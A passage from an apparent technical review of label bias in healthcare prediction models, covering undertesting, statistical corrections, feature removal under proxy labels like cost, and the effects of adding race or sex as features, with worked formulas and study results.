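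A gap can also arise when an illness causes different symptoms in different groups, as heart attacks can in women and men, but doctors decide whom to test based on one group's symptoms. In any of these cases, the model's low scores may discourage doctors from testing the same people, which keeps their illnesses out of the next round of training data.

Adding more patients from the undertested group won't fix the labels. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) switched some of a disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in seven datasets, which has the same effect as lowering the chance of detection. In separate runs, they removed some or all of the group's members from the training data. When they tested the models on unaltered data, removing people did less harm than the field usually assumes. Wrong labels could do far more harm,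 especially when the features revealed group membership.

### Testing a sample of patients directly

The most reliable fix is to test people whether or not a doctor suspects illness. Coots and colleagues illustrate this with diabetes, using data on about 18,000 adults from a US national health survey that includes a blood test. Their label combines the test result with whether each person reported ever being diagnosed with diabetes by a doctor. They note that a label based on self-reports alone would mainly measure diagnosis, and a model trained on it could underestimate risk in groups with less access to care.

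A health system could test a random sample of its own members and calculate, for each group:

detection rate = ill people with a recorded diagnosis / all ill people in the sample

Dividing the group's recorded rate of illness by its detection rate gives an estimate of the true rate. This corrects the group's average but doesn't identify which untested patients are ill. To correct individual predictions, the developer would have to train the model on data from the sampled patients, or at least use that data to adjust its scores.

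The number of people to test depends on how common the illness is. If the records capture about 70% of cases, estimating that share to within five percentage points takes roughly 320 ill people per group. Finding that many means testing about 1,600 people in each group if the illness affects 20% of members, or about 16,000 if it affects 2%.

The method assumes that people who agree to a test resemble those who don't. Someone who can't get to a clinic may not get to a testing site either, so the sample should come from the membership list rather than from people who already attend, and some tests may have to happen at home. A national survey avoids some of this work but is a poor substitute for local data, because a care management model needs each person's claims history alongside the test result. The diabetes models in the example used only age and body mass index, plus race in one version.

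### Asking the patient

Blood tests can't measure pain, and doctors' usual measures of its physical causes may work less well for some groups. Pierson, Cutler and colleagues examined this in a 2021 study of knee osteoarthritis, a disease that damages the joint. Black patients reported more pain than other patients even when radiologists had graded their X-rays as equally severe. The extra pain could come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from knee damage missed by the standard grading system, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations.

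The study used data on 4,172 people across the United States who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. They had X-rays and rated the pain in each knee as part of the research, so neither measure depended on what their own doctors suspected. Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale. Among knees with the same X-ray grade, the gap was still 9.7 points.

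The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the patient's own pain score from the X-ray, instead of the radiologist's grade. They developed it on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 people and tested it on another 1,295 people. Among knees with the same predicted score, the racial gap fell to 6.1 points. The new measure accounted for 43% of the racial gap (95% interval 33% to 56%), compared with 9% for the standard grade. It also accounted for about twice as much of the gap by income as the standard grade did, and 3.6 times as much of the gap by education.

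The network predicted pain better than the standard grade even among patients of the same race, so its advantage could not have come only from recognising race in the image and predicting more pain for Black patients. A network trained without any Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the standard grade, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large but diverse samples.

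In a simulated rule for knee replacement surgery, using the network's measure instead of the standard grade raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%. The study didn't test whether those patients would benefit from surgery. The network's measure accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the standard grade.

For care management, the equivalent would be to ask members about their pain, daily activities or ability to manage an illness, and train a model on the answers. This assumes that different groups use the scale in the same way. If members of one group tend to play down their symptoms, the label will again understate their need. Such data are also scarce. According to National Academies slides on the knee study, every hospital has X-rays with a radiologist's interpretation, but X-rays linked to the patient's experience of pain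 are much harder to find.

### Modelling who gets tested

Statistical corrections use the existing records. The simplest is to train only on tested patients, whose labels are presumably right. This works if tested patients are no sicker than untested patients with the same recorded features. But it can discard most of the data, and the resulting model may be unreliable for patients unlike any of the tested patients.

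Chang and Wiens propose a method that uses the untested patients too:

1. Train an illness model on the tested patients.
2. Train a second model to estimate each patient's chance of getting a test, using their features and their group.
3. Keep the test results as labels for tested patients. Give each untested patient the illness model's current estimate instead of a 0.
4. Retrain the illness model on these labels, then repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates settle.

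The retraining step minimises the sum, over all patients, of:

L(Q, ŷ) + Q × L(ỹ, ŷ × t̂)

L is the penalty for a wrong prediction, Q is the label from step 3, ŷ is the predicted chance of illness and t̂ is the estimated chance of a test. The first part keeps the prediction close to the filled-in label. The second part lowers the predicted chance of illness for an untested patient, especially if similar patients usually get tested. It has little effect on people who rarely get tested, so their blank records don't count as strong evidence of health.

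In the main simulation, doctors tested a quarter of the patients. Treating everyone else as healthy gave an AUC of 0.657, and the new method raised this to 0.787. Training only on tested patients did slightly better, at 0.815, but was less consistent between groups. Across the simulated illnesses, its largest gap between the two groups' accuracy curves was 0.083, compared with 0.060 for the new method. Every method reduced bias poorly when testing was very rare, while training only on tested patients was enough when testing was common.

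The researchers also tested the method on data from 5,301 hospital patients, about 90% of whom had received the blood culture used to define sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They treated the recorded outcomes as true, hid some of them according to simulated testing rules, and compared the methods' performance. The new method recovered the missing information well, with an AUC of 0.620 compared with 0.633 for a model trained on the full labels. However, neither model predicted sepsis well (0.5 is no better than chance), and three of the eight alternatives had a smaller typical gap between Black and White patients than the new method.

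The method assumes that, among patients with the same recorded features, group affects the chance of being tested but not the chance of being ill. That is doubtful in care management, because claims codes miss much of what makes people ill, including many effects of poverty. The method also can't learn from patients who have no chance of being tested. When t̂ is zero, the second part of the formula is the same whatever the prediction, so the model can only extrapolate from other patients.

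*A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (Sadhuka, Lin and colleagues, 2025) allows for doctors who know more than the record shows, such as that a patient's speech is slurred. It covers a series of emergency department decisions in which doctors send a patient home, to a hospital ward or to intensive care. The dataset shows whether a patient died in hospital only if doctors admitted them. The model treats the doctor's estimate of risk as a random draw whose average depends on the recorded features and whose spread allows for unrecorded knowledge. In the model, doctors admit the patient if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Fitting the admissions and deaths together lets the researchers estimate both the risks and the thresholds.

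On simulated data, the model's average calibration error was 0.040, compared with 0.155 for the best of the simpler models. This test favoured the model because the researchers generated the data from its assumptions. They then applied it to about 425,000 emergency visits in Boston. The estimated risk of death required for admission to intensive care was 5.1% for women and 4.5% for men. For admission to hospital, it was 0.43% for women and 0.32% for men.

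Sadhuka and colleagues stress that these differences are small and that the model can't explain them. Women might, for example, arrive more often when beds are short. The data don't include outcomes for patients who went home, so the researchers could test the model's predictions of death only on admitted patients. For everyone else, the estimates rely on assumptions about how doctors judge risk and act on it.

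### What AEquity can and cannot detect

A health system that can't collect new data might want to know which of its existing labels is least biased. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues designed AEquity, the method mentioned earlier, to find this out before anyone deploys a model (*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, 2025). They tried it on the synthetic version of the 2019 data.

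AEquity uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each patient's data and then approximately reconstructs it. For each group, the researchers train the network on samples of increasing size and plot how the reconstruction error falls. They use the curvature of that plot to calculate a score, which is the base-2 logarithm of a sample size. A higher score means that the group's data are harder to learn and the network needs more examples.

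To compare labels, the researchers calculate separate scores for the Black and White patients whom each label places in the high-risk category. If the scores differ, the label has probably selected different kinds of patients in the two groups. With total cost as the label, the difference was 0.47 (95% interval 0.36 to 0.52), equivalent to a sample-size ratio of about 1.4. With active chronic conditions, the interval was −0.04 to 0.16, so they found no clear difference. Among low-risk patients, clear differences remained under every label, though they were smallest for chronic conditions.

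The AEquity result agrees with the original audit about which label is better, but it doesn't show that chronic conditions are an unbiased label. AEquity compares how easily a network can learn the two groups' recorded data, without an independent measure of how sick the patients are. If doctors miss a quarter of Black patients' illnesses, those illnesses may be absent from the features as well as from every candidate label. The recorded data could then be equally easy to learn in both groups even though the Black patients were sicker. Conversely, if two groups are equally sick, one group's data may still be harder to learn because its members have a wider variety of illnesses.

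AEquity therefore can't reliably detect under-recording that affects every candidate label. It will still rank the labels, but the one with the smallest difference may only be the least biased of several biased labels. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who finds systematic distortion may need new gold-standard labels. When they applied AEquity to chest X-rays, they didn't examine label bias because no better labels were available for comparison.

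### Which outside data would settle the question

The records show only the product of the illness rate and the detection rate. A recorded rate of 12% fits a group in which 15% of people are ill and doctors find 80% of the cases, but also one in which 20% are ill and doctors find 60%. However many patients the dataset includes, no method can distinguish these two situations from the records without adding an assumption. That limit also applies to the measures that Ceccon and colleagues propose for detecting bias without outside data.

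For illnesses that have an accurate test, testing a random sample would show how many cases go unrecorded. If a clinic began testing all its patients, regardless of symptoms, the results would provide similar evidence about those patients.

Comparing rates of late complications is a cheaper but weaker way to check for missed diagnoses. If Black patients with no recorded kidney disease went on to need emergency dialysis more often than White patients with similar records, missed diagnoses would be a likely explanation. Differences in treatment or in how fast the disease progressed could also produce this pattern, and the comparison would come too late to help the patients in it.

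Better labels would still leave the model with incomplete information about the patients it scores. Even if its developer trained it on accurate blood tests, the model would have few recorded diagnoses or prescriptions to use for someone who hasn't seen a doctor for two years.

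## Removing features when the label is biased

A developer may have to use cost as the label because the health system has bills but no reliable health data, or because the insurer paying for the model wants a cost forecast. The developer can still change the features. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that a feature can improve predictions of a proxy label, such as cost, and worsen predictions of the true outcome, such as health need. Developers commonly include every available feature, which statisticians call the kitchen-sink approach, because they expect a useful feature to improve the predictions and the fitting process to give a useless one almost no weight. This reasoning is sound for predicting the label but can fail for predicting the true outcome.

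### The theorem

Take a model that predicts next year's cost. Y is the true outcome, illness next year, and Y′ is the proxy, cost next year. X is the set of features the developer will certainly keep, such as current diagnoses, and Z is the feature in question, such as past spending. The developer has a choice of two scores:

full = E[Y′ | X, Z]

small = E[Y′ | X]

Each is the best possible prediction of cost from its features. Theorem 1 gives the difference between their average squared errors as predictions of illness:

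E[(full − Y)²] − E[(small − Y)²] = E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)] − 2E[Cov(full, Y | X)]

If the result is positive, the full score is worse and the developer should leave Z out. Var is the variance, and the first two terms on the right give the variation in cost that past spending explains beyond what diagnoses explain. That amount is never negative, so it can only count against the full score. Cov, the covariance, is positive here if, among patients with the same diagnoses, those with higher full scores tend to be sicker. The full score is better only if this last term outweighs the others.

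It may seem odd that explaining more of the variation in cost counts against a feature. The proof shows why. Let D = full − small, the amount by which past spending moves a patient's score. Then:

(full − Y)² = (small − Y)² + D² + 2D × small − 2D × Y

Among patients with the same diagnoses, the small score is the same for everyone, and it equals the average of their full scores. D therefore averages zero in each such group, and so does 2D × small. Averaging over all patients leaves:

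difference in error = E[D²] − 2E[D × Y]

Adding past spending spreads out the scores of patients who had the same score under the small model. The first term is the error this spread adds, and the second is the improvement if the scores move closer to Y. When Y is cost, the improvement is exactly twice the added error, so more information always helps, but when Y is illness, there may be no improvement.

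Corollary 1 turns this into a simpler test for a single feature that enters the score in a straight line, so that full = f(X) + cZ. The developer should leave Z out if it changes the score and either of these conditions holds:

E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] = 0

sign(E[Cov(Y, Z | X)]) = −sign(E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)])

Developers should leave out a feature if, given the other features, it is associated with the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions, or if it is unrelated to the true outcome.

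A feature can fail to meet these conditions and still do harm. Let t be the average increase in illness that goes with one more unit of Z among patients with the same X. Substituting the straight-line score into the theorem gives:

difference in error = c × (c − 2t) × E[Var(Z | X)]

If c is positive, the small score is better whenever t is less than half of c. Suppose the developer converts the score from dollars into chronic conditions, and an extra $1,000 of past spending raises it by 0.10 conditions. If patients who spent that extra $1,000 have only 0.04 more conditions, including past spending makes the score worse, even though patients who spent more do have more conditions. If they have 0.06 more, including it makes the score better. Whether past spending helps therefore depends on how the developer converts dollars into conditions, but the signs in the corollary do not.

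This does not apply when the errors in the label are purely random. The paper's 2023 preprint includes a proof that if cost were illness plus noise unrelated to the features, adding features could not make the best prediction worse.

### Can past spending point the wrong way?

Overall, patients who spent more last year are sicker. But among patients with the same recorded diagnoses, those who spent more can be healthier.

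In a hypothetical example, two patients each have four recorded conditions. One sees doctors easily and has a complete record. The other rarely gets to a clinic and has two more conditions that nobody has diagnosed. Each condition costs $2,000 a year, diagnosed or not, and easy access adds $6,000 for specialists and follow-up visits.

| | Easy access | Poor access |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded conditions | 4 | 4 |
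| Actual conditions | 4 | 6 |
| Spending last year | $14,000 | $12,000 |
| Expected spending next year | $14,000 | $12,000 |

A model that uses only diagnoses gives both patients the same score. Adding past spending improves the cost forecast but ranks the healthier patient higher.

The reversal happens because a recorded diagnosis depends on both illness and access to care. Statisticians call a variable with two causes a collider. Among people with the same value of a collider, more of one cause usually means less of the other. So among patients with the same number of diagnoses, those with good access to care probably have fewer undiagnosed illnesses than those with poor access.

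If easy access added $3,000 instead of $6,000 in this example, the two patients would spend $11,000 and $12,000, and past spending would correctly identify the sicker one. Past spending can also show severity, which diagnosis codes record poorly. Of two people with heart failure, the one with large hospital bills last year is probably in worse health. The theorem doesn't show whether access or severity has the stronger effect on spending in a given population.

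Past spending may also reflect enrolment in the programme itself. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) re-analysed the data released after the 2019 audit and found that cost, used as a measure of health, misclassified enrolled and unenrolled patients at very different rates. One explanation is that enrolled patients are supervised more closely and so get more care for the same number of conditions. If so, patients could keep a high score partly because they are already on the programme. However, enrolment wasn't random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

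### The test with 150 and 128 features

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on the released care management data. They trained two models to predict the following year's medical costs. One used 150 features, covering current health, past spending, age, sex and race. The other used 128 features, all about current health. For each model, they selected the highest-scoring patients for programmes of various sizes and counted how many of those selected had at least three chronic illnesses the following year.

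The smaller model enrolled more of these high-need patients at every capacity, and it also enrolled more Black patients. The researchers attribute this to the larger model being better at finding people who would be expensive, who were disproportionately White. The result usefully extends the theorem, which concerns squared error, because a programme with limited places only needs the right people at the top of the ranking.

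The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing past spending, because the researchers removed the demographic features at the same time. Removing race could account for some of the gain. Black patients cost less than equally sick White patients, so a cost model that uses race can score them lower, although race can be a helpful feature under a better label. The commercial algorithm already excluded race, so the same change might improve it less than the comparison suggests.

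The data are also synthetic. According to *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, they preserve the averages and covariances of the original records and can be used to reproduce the audit's main analyses. They may represent rare combinations of illnesses less accurately, and these combinations matter most when a programme takes only the top few per cent of patients.

The smaller model performed better in this test even though under-recording of illness probably favored the larger one. The outcome was recorded chronic illness, and patients with high past spending have had more chances to get a diagnosis.

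A developer who has this outcome for every patient would normally get better results by training on it directly, as in the relabelling experiments. Removing features is mainly useful when cost is the only label available for training.

A hospital nearly made the opposite mistake with a different label. In UChicago News' *How algorithms can create inequality in health care*, the physician Marshall Chin describes a University of Chicago Medicine project to find patients who were likely to go home early and give them case managers to clear any remaining obstacles to discharge. Adding the patient's zip code made the model more accurate. But patients from poor or predominantly African-American neighbourhoods tended to stay longer, so the model would have sent the extra help to a whiter and more affluent group. The analysts noticed and brought in the hospital's diversity and equity committee. Zip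 code predicted the label well, but patients in the zip codes that predicted early discharge probably needed less help. This is the pattern in Corollary 1, although Chin gives no measurements of need.

### Choosing features without seeing the true outcome

Applying the corollary requires knowing how a feature varies with cost and how it varies with illness. The developer can calculate the first relationship from the billing data but usually doesn't know the second, since a developer who knew every patient's true illness would have used it as the label.

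Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample of patients and using it to compare sets of features. The sample may be large enough for this even if it is too small to train a model. If a health system randomly tests patients to measure under-recording, it could use those results too. The developer would train both cost models on the full billing data and check which one ranked the tested patients better.

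Without any such sample, the developer can simulate the true outcome under a range of assumptions. The researchers did this with 25,918 felony cases, where the available label was a future arrest and nobody could observe who had committed another crime. They varied the assumed relationship between living in a heavily policed area and reoffending, and compared models with and without location. The model without location was better whenever the assumed relationship was negative, and the model with location was better when the relationship was strongly enough positive. A care management developer could do the same for past spending and undiagnosed illness. If the model without past spending is better under every plausible assumption, removing the feature is a reasonably safe choice. If the better model depends on the assumption, the developer needs to find out how past spending is actually related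 to undiagnosed illness.

The researchers also advise particular caution with features that have no obvious bearing on the risk. These often add little to predictions of the true outcome and may make them worse. This is a clearer reason to remove zip code than to remove past spending, which does contain some information about illness.

### Removed information can come back

After the past spending column is deleted, a model can still reconstruct much of that spending if it has last year's procedures, prescriptions and specialist visits. In the theorem's terms, leaving out Z removes only the differences in past spending between patients with the same X. The small score still includes any information X contains about access to care.

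The same is true of group membership. Ceccon and colleagues trained a second model to predict each person's group from the remaining features, to measure how much those features revealed. In an income dataset, the model predicted gender with an AUC of 0.93. When the researchers switched all of the women's favourable training labels to unfavourable ones, the gap between men and women in correctly predicted favourable outcomes grew from 0.08 to 0.55. In an employment dataset, where the features revealed ethnicity less well (an AUC of 0.68), the same change increased the gap only from 0.05 to 0.09. Removing the features most correlated with the group, one at a time, weakened the effect of the bad labels in both datasets, and more so in the income data.

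Information about race is especially hard to remove from written notes. *Write It Like You See It* (2022) removed direct statements of race from nursing notes from two large hospitals. Models could still predict patients' race accurately, partly because mentions of bruising and rashes were strong signs that a patient was White. The 42 physicians given the same notes could not predict race accurately. In a simulation, models trained on the redacted notes reproduced existing biases in treatment. Redaction does help in some cases. The review *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* cites one in which removing gendered language from clinical notes reduced gender bias in medical classification without a loss of accuracy.

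Deleting every feature that reveals race is a different rule from the corollary, and it can be a bad one. Kidney disease, for example, may be more common in one group and so help reveal who belongs to it, but it should stay in the model because it is a serious illness that raises both cost and need.

### Starting from a list of relevant measures

In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) propose that developers ask experts what matters and use only those features, rather than start with every feature and delete the ones that look harmful. Their experiment concerns university admissions, not health care.

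The researchers took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy and treated the admissions officers' scores as the truth. They created biased labels by raising men's scores and lowering women's, and trained models on those labels. Models usually receive written material as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the text. These embeddings predicted the applicant's gender almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.996. Even after the researchers replaced names, pronouns and other explicit signs of gender, the AUC was 0.812.

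Another standard method, orthogonalisation, removes all information about the group from the features. If it works completely, each group's share of the people selected equals its share of the people considered. Isley and colleagues object that this penalises a group that is better qualified on average. The penalty would be worse in care management, where it would fall on the sicker group. Black patients made up about 12% of the patient-years in the 2019 audit and 17.7% of those the commercial score automatically identified. A score with no racial information would have cut their share to about 12%.

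For their own method, the researchers worked with admissions staff to define a rubric of 396 measures, such as grades in particular courses, years of work experience and the strength of recommendation letters. A language model scored each application on these measures. When the labels were most biased, a model using ordinary embeddings admitted almost no women when selecting the top 20%. Models using the rubric showed virtually no gender bias when the researchers changed the apparent gender of an application. The classes they selected were also the most balanced and had the highest original scores.

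The result fits Theorem 1. Models with the embeddings predicted the biased labels more accurately than the rubric models did, but predicted the original scores less accurately. Officers had based their scores almost entirely on things the rubric covered, so once a model had the rubric, the rest of the text added little information about the true outcome.

That setting was favourable because the rubric came from the staff of the programme whose scores were treated as the truth, and because the artificial bias depended only on gender. In care management, clinicians could draw up a similar list of blood pressure readings, kidney function and recent hospital stays. But no list defines a patient's need, and poor access to care would leave gaps in many entries.

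Isley and colleagues also point out that biased labels can distort the weights on relevant features. If women do more public service, for example, labels biased against women can teach a model to undervalue public service. The 128-feature care management model has the same weakness. It uses only health information, but it weights each illness by what patients with that illness cost, so it will give too little weight to an illness that often goes untreated.

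## Adding race or sex as a feature

Adding race as a feature can correct a model's underestimate of a group or make it worse, depending mainly on what the model predicts. Removing features can improve a model that predicts cost, but when the label is sound, leaving out race or sex can cause a model to underestimate a group. A *race-aware* model uses the patient's recorded race as a feature, and a *race-unaware* model does not.

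### What a race-unaware model averages away

Suppose there are two groups of patients, B and W, and X is everything else the model uses. For patients with a given X, the best race-unaware prediction is the average of the two groups' outcomes, weighted by each group's share of those patients:

E[Y | X] = P(B | X) × E[Y | X, B] + P(W | X) × E[Y | X, W]

Subtracting this from group B's own average gives the amount by which the model underestimates that group:

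E[Y | X, B] − E[Y | X] = P(W | X) × (E[Y | X, B] − E[Y | X, W])

If patients with the same features have the same average outcome in both groups, adding race does not improve the predictions. If the averages differ, a model without race makes a larger error for the smaller group, because its prediction is closer to the larger group's average. A model that includes race can predict each group's average separately.

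Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, using the national health survey described earlier and a model that estimates diabetes risk from age and body mass index, but not race or ethnicity. Among Asian adults with an estimated risk of 1%, about 2% had diabetes. Among White adults with an estimated risk of 2%, slightly under 1.5% had it. Adding race and ethnicity to the model made its predictions largely match the actual rates. Unequal access to a doctor is unlikely to explain the gap, because the label included a blood test.

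The general argument for using race whenever it is predictive is that a doctor who knows a patient's race can always ignore it, so knowing it cannot make the best available decision worse on average. Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022) formalize this argument in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions* and conclude that patients of every race have better expected health when doctors use race alongside the other features. In their model, this holds whether race stands in for ancestry, poverty or something else, and however imperfectly it does so.

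The argument is sound when a doctor uses predictions of one patient's health to choose that patient's treatment. Care management often differs because the model may predict cost instead of health, and giving one patient a place means that another doesn't get one.

### A family history that means less

In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson studied an unevenly recorded feature. They predicted which of 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 would develop colorectal cancer within 10 years. None had had the disease before. The adults were recruited mainly at community health centres in 12 southeastern states, and about 69% were Black and the rest White.

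Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a family history of the disease (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely not to know (7.2% against 4.4%), yet a slightly higher share of them developed the cancer (1.5% against 1.3%). When the researchers fitted a separate model to each group, White participants with a known family history had 1.74 times the odds of cancer of those without one. For Black participants the ratio was 0.98, so a reported family history had essentially no predictive value in their model.

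A race-unaware model has to give family history a single weight. Here that weight corresponded to an odds ratio of 1.26, too low for White participants and too high for Black ones. The race-aware model had two extra terms:

log-odds of cancer = other features + 0.59F + 0.32B − 0.57(F × B)

F is 1 for a known family history and B is 1 for a Black participant. The 0.32 raises every Black participant's predicted risk. The last term, an *interaction*, lets family history count differently in the two groups. Converting the weights back into odds, relative to a White participant with no known family history, gives:

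| | No known family history | Known family history |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| Black participants | 1.38 | 1.40 |

The race-unaware model underpredicted Black participants' risk and overpredicted White participants' risk, and the race-aware model was better calibrated for both. Adding race raised Black participants' share of the half with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. The 66.1% was below their share of the whole sample, even though they had the higher cancer rate. Their share rose similarly in the top 25%, 10% and 1%.

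Adding race hardly changed the AUC, which rose from 0.606 to 0.613 overall, from 0.608 to 0.611 among Black participants and from 0.612 to 0.613 among White participants. Part of the correction adds the same amount to every Black participant's score. This changes calibration but leaves their order, and so the AUC within the group, unchanged. A developer who looked only at AUC would miss that part and might conclude that race was not worth including.

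Uneven recording probably explains only part of the result. About 94% of Black participants had no known family history, so most of the change in their scores came from the odds ratio of 1.38. If a tenth of those people did have a family history, and it raised their odds by 80%, as it did for White participants, the group's average risk would be about 8% higher, well short of 38%. The researchers attribute the higher odds to several factors, including differences in screening, access to care and environment.

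If missing reports were the only problem, a reported family history would also remain fairly informative. In the same example, Black participants who reported one should have about 1.67 times the odds of cancer of those who didn't, but the study's 95% interval for that ratio is 0.75 to 1.34. Some of the reported histories may also have been wrong. The results held up when the researchers coded "don't know" differently, changed the definition of the cancer outcome, and added education, income and insurance. Whatever the cause, the race-aware model corrects the predictions as long as the cancer label is sound.

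*Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race* reports a similar result in a second dataset, with separate models for European American and African American patients. The variable selection procedure kept family history in the European American model (odds ratio 1.83) but dropped it from the African American model. Such procedures often drop real predictors when data are limited, so this is supporting evidence at best.

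The correction also lowers some people's scores. In *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, including race gave the best calibration in every group. The model with race also flagged more of the Black and Hispanic women who later developed advanced cancer, but fewer of the Asian and White women who did.

Adding race might help the UC Davis care management model, which understated Black and Hispanic patients' risk of a hospital stay, possibly because of gaps in their records. The model could then treat an empty record as weaker evidence of good health for groups that see doctors less often, but it could not identify which patients with empty records were ill.

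### With cost as the label, race can lower the wrong scores

The same arithmetic disadvantages Black patients when Y is cost. In the 2019 audit, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and they made up about 12% of patient-years. If a cost model's only feature is the number of conditions, and the 12% share is the same at every number, adding race would lower each Black patient's predicted cost by about $1,590 (0.88 × $1,801) and raise each White patient's by about $215. The cost forecast would improve, but equally sick Black and White patients would move further apart in the ranking.

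The effect of adding race depends on the other features. The audited commercial score used detailed past costs, and Black patients' later costs were 3% to 4% higher than those of White patients with the same score. Adding race would therefore probably have changed the scores little, and might even have raised Black patients' scores slightly. The manufacturer's decision to exclude race gave Black patients almost no protection, because the other features already captured the effect of lower spending on their care.

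Race explains more of the remaining variation in cost when a model is built mainly on diagnoses. Medicare uses such a model to set payments for its members' care, and *Risk Adjustment And Promoting Health Equity In Population-Based Payment* (2023) reports that it overpredicts spending on Black and Hispanic members by $376 to $1,264 a year. After the model's adjustments, these members had worse health than White members but cost less. The overprediction helps them because whoever is responsible for their care receives more than past spending would justify. Adding race would make the payments more accurate but smaller. RevCycleIntelligence's *Should Population-Based Payments Account for Social Risk Factors?* reports that the researchers warned this could entrench disparities. Adding race would also lower a Black patient's predicted cost if the score were used for enrolment instead of payment.

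A developer can also use group membership without making it a feature. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* describes regressions that balance overall fit against fit for particular groups during training. The developer needs patients' race to train such a model, but the finished model does not use it to score anyone.

A label based on doctors' decisions raises a similar problem. Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, used 376,211 visits to a Boston emergency department, where doctors admitted 43.4% of White patients, 28.6% of Black patients and 25.0% of Hispanic patients. They trained neural networks to predict admission from age, sex, vital signs, urgency, main complaint and how and when the patient arrived. Adding race raised the predicted chance of admission by an average of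 1.9 percentage points for White patients, and lowered it by 3.1 points for Black patients and 5.0 points for Hispanic patients. The AUC went from 0.838 to 0.839.

The researchers then duplicated records until every group was as large as the White group, and retrained both models. The increase for White patients grew to 3.2 points and the decrease for Black patients shrank to 1.5 points. The averaging formula implies roughly this result, since the race-unaware prediction was no longer so close to the White average. When the researchers shuffled the race labels before scoring, the shifts nearly disappeared, so the effect came from race.

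Neither model shows who needed a hospital bed. If White patients were sicker in ways the features missed, the race-aware model estimated need more accurately. But if doctors sent home Black patients they should have admitted, it reproduced that error more closely. Distinguishing between these explanations would require data on what happened to the patients afterwards.

Including sex as a feature in a cost model can have the same effect, which may be why the model Modenesi and colleagues tested overstated women's illness relative to men's.

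These cases support one of the main objections to using race. Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020) warn in *Hidden in plain sight* that race-adjusted algorithms could lead to diagnostic errors and delays in care. One of their examples is FRAX, a calculator that estimates the risk of a broken bone and usually gives Black patients a lower risk than otherwise similar patients. They worry that doctors might therefore do too little to prevent or treat osteoporosis in Black patients.

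Manski and colleagues respond with an argument from FRAX's defenders that Black patients with osteoporosis get less treatment even after accounting for their lower fracture risk, and that accurate risk estimates make this shortfall visible. This is a good reply for fractures, which are harder to miss than most illnesses. It fails for models that predict cost, because a lower predicted cost doesn't mean that a patient needs less care.

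### How many decisions change

A race-unaware model can be badly calibrated and still lead to the same decision for nearly everyone. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues measured this in their diabetes example. They set the cost of a screening test at 1 unit, which they valued at about $100 including time off work, and the benefit of finding a case at 70 units. The expected gain from testing someone is then:

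gain = 70 × risk − 1

Testing breaks even at a risk of 1/70, or about 1.4%, close to the 1.5% cutoff that current guidelines imply. A person with a 10% risk gains 6 units, or $600, from a test, while a person with a 2% risk gains 0.4 units, or $40. A model that wrongly puts the person with a 2% risk below the cutoff therefore does that person limited harm.

In their later review of health care algorithms, Coots and colleagues report that 94% of people would get the same recommendation from either model. Using race raised the total benefit, measured against testing nobody, by 0.2%. According to the 2023 diabetes paper, 97% of Black adults and 96% of Hispanic adults got the same recommendation, but only 84% of Asian adults did. The gain was worth nearly $8 per Asian adult, $1.60 per White adult (from avoiding unnecessary tests) and five cents or less per Black or Hispanic adult.

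Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, repeated the analysis with established race-aware models for three other diseases. They made race-unaware versions by averaging each person's predictions across racial groups, weighting each group by its share of people with the same risk factors. The benefits below are on a scale where one correct treatment or scan counts as 1 before costs.

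| Decision | Same decision with and without race | Benefit of race-unaware model per 10,000 people | Extra benefit from adding race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statins to prevent heart disease | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Drugs to prevent breast cancer | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Scans for lung cancer | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

These gains are small because of where the cutoff is. Doctors recommend a test or a statin when its benefits outweigh its drawbacks for the patient, so people near the cutoff have little to gain or lose. A care management programme sets its cutoff by the number of places it has, so the first patient it turns away may have had much to gain from the help.

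The researchers imagine that only people with a heart disease risk above 12%, the riskiest quarter, could receive statins. Using race would then raise the benefit to Black patients by about 80 per 10,000, or 15%, over the 533 from the race-unaware model. The same change would move lower-risk Hispanic, Asian and White patients out of the treated group, and some of them would have benefited too. Each time one patient replaces another, the population therefore gains the difference between their risks.

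So the 94% figure is weak evidence about care management. It supports leaving race out of a calculator that helps people decide about a cheap test, particularly if including it would damage patients' trust. When care-management places are scarce, the choice to include race affects more people's care, and has a larger effect on each of them. *Predictably unequal* makes a similar ethical distinction between using race to move someone up or down a queue for something everybody wants and using it to help a patient choose a treatment.

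### Colorectal cancer recurrence with and without race

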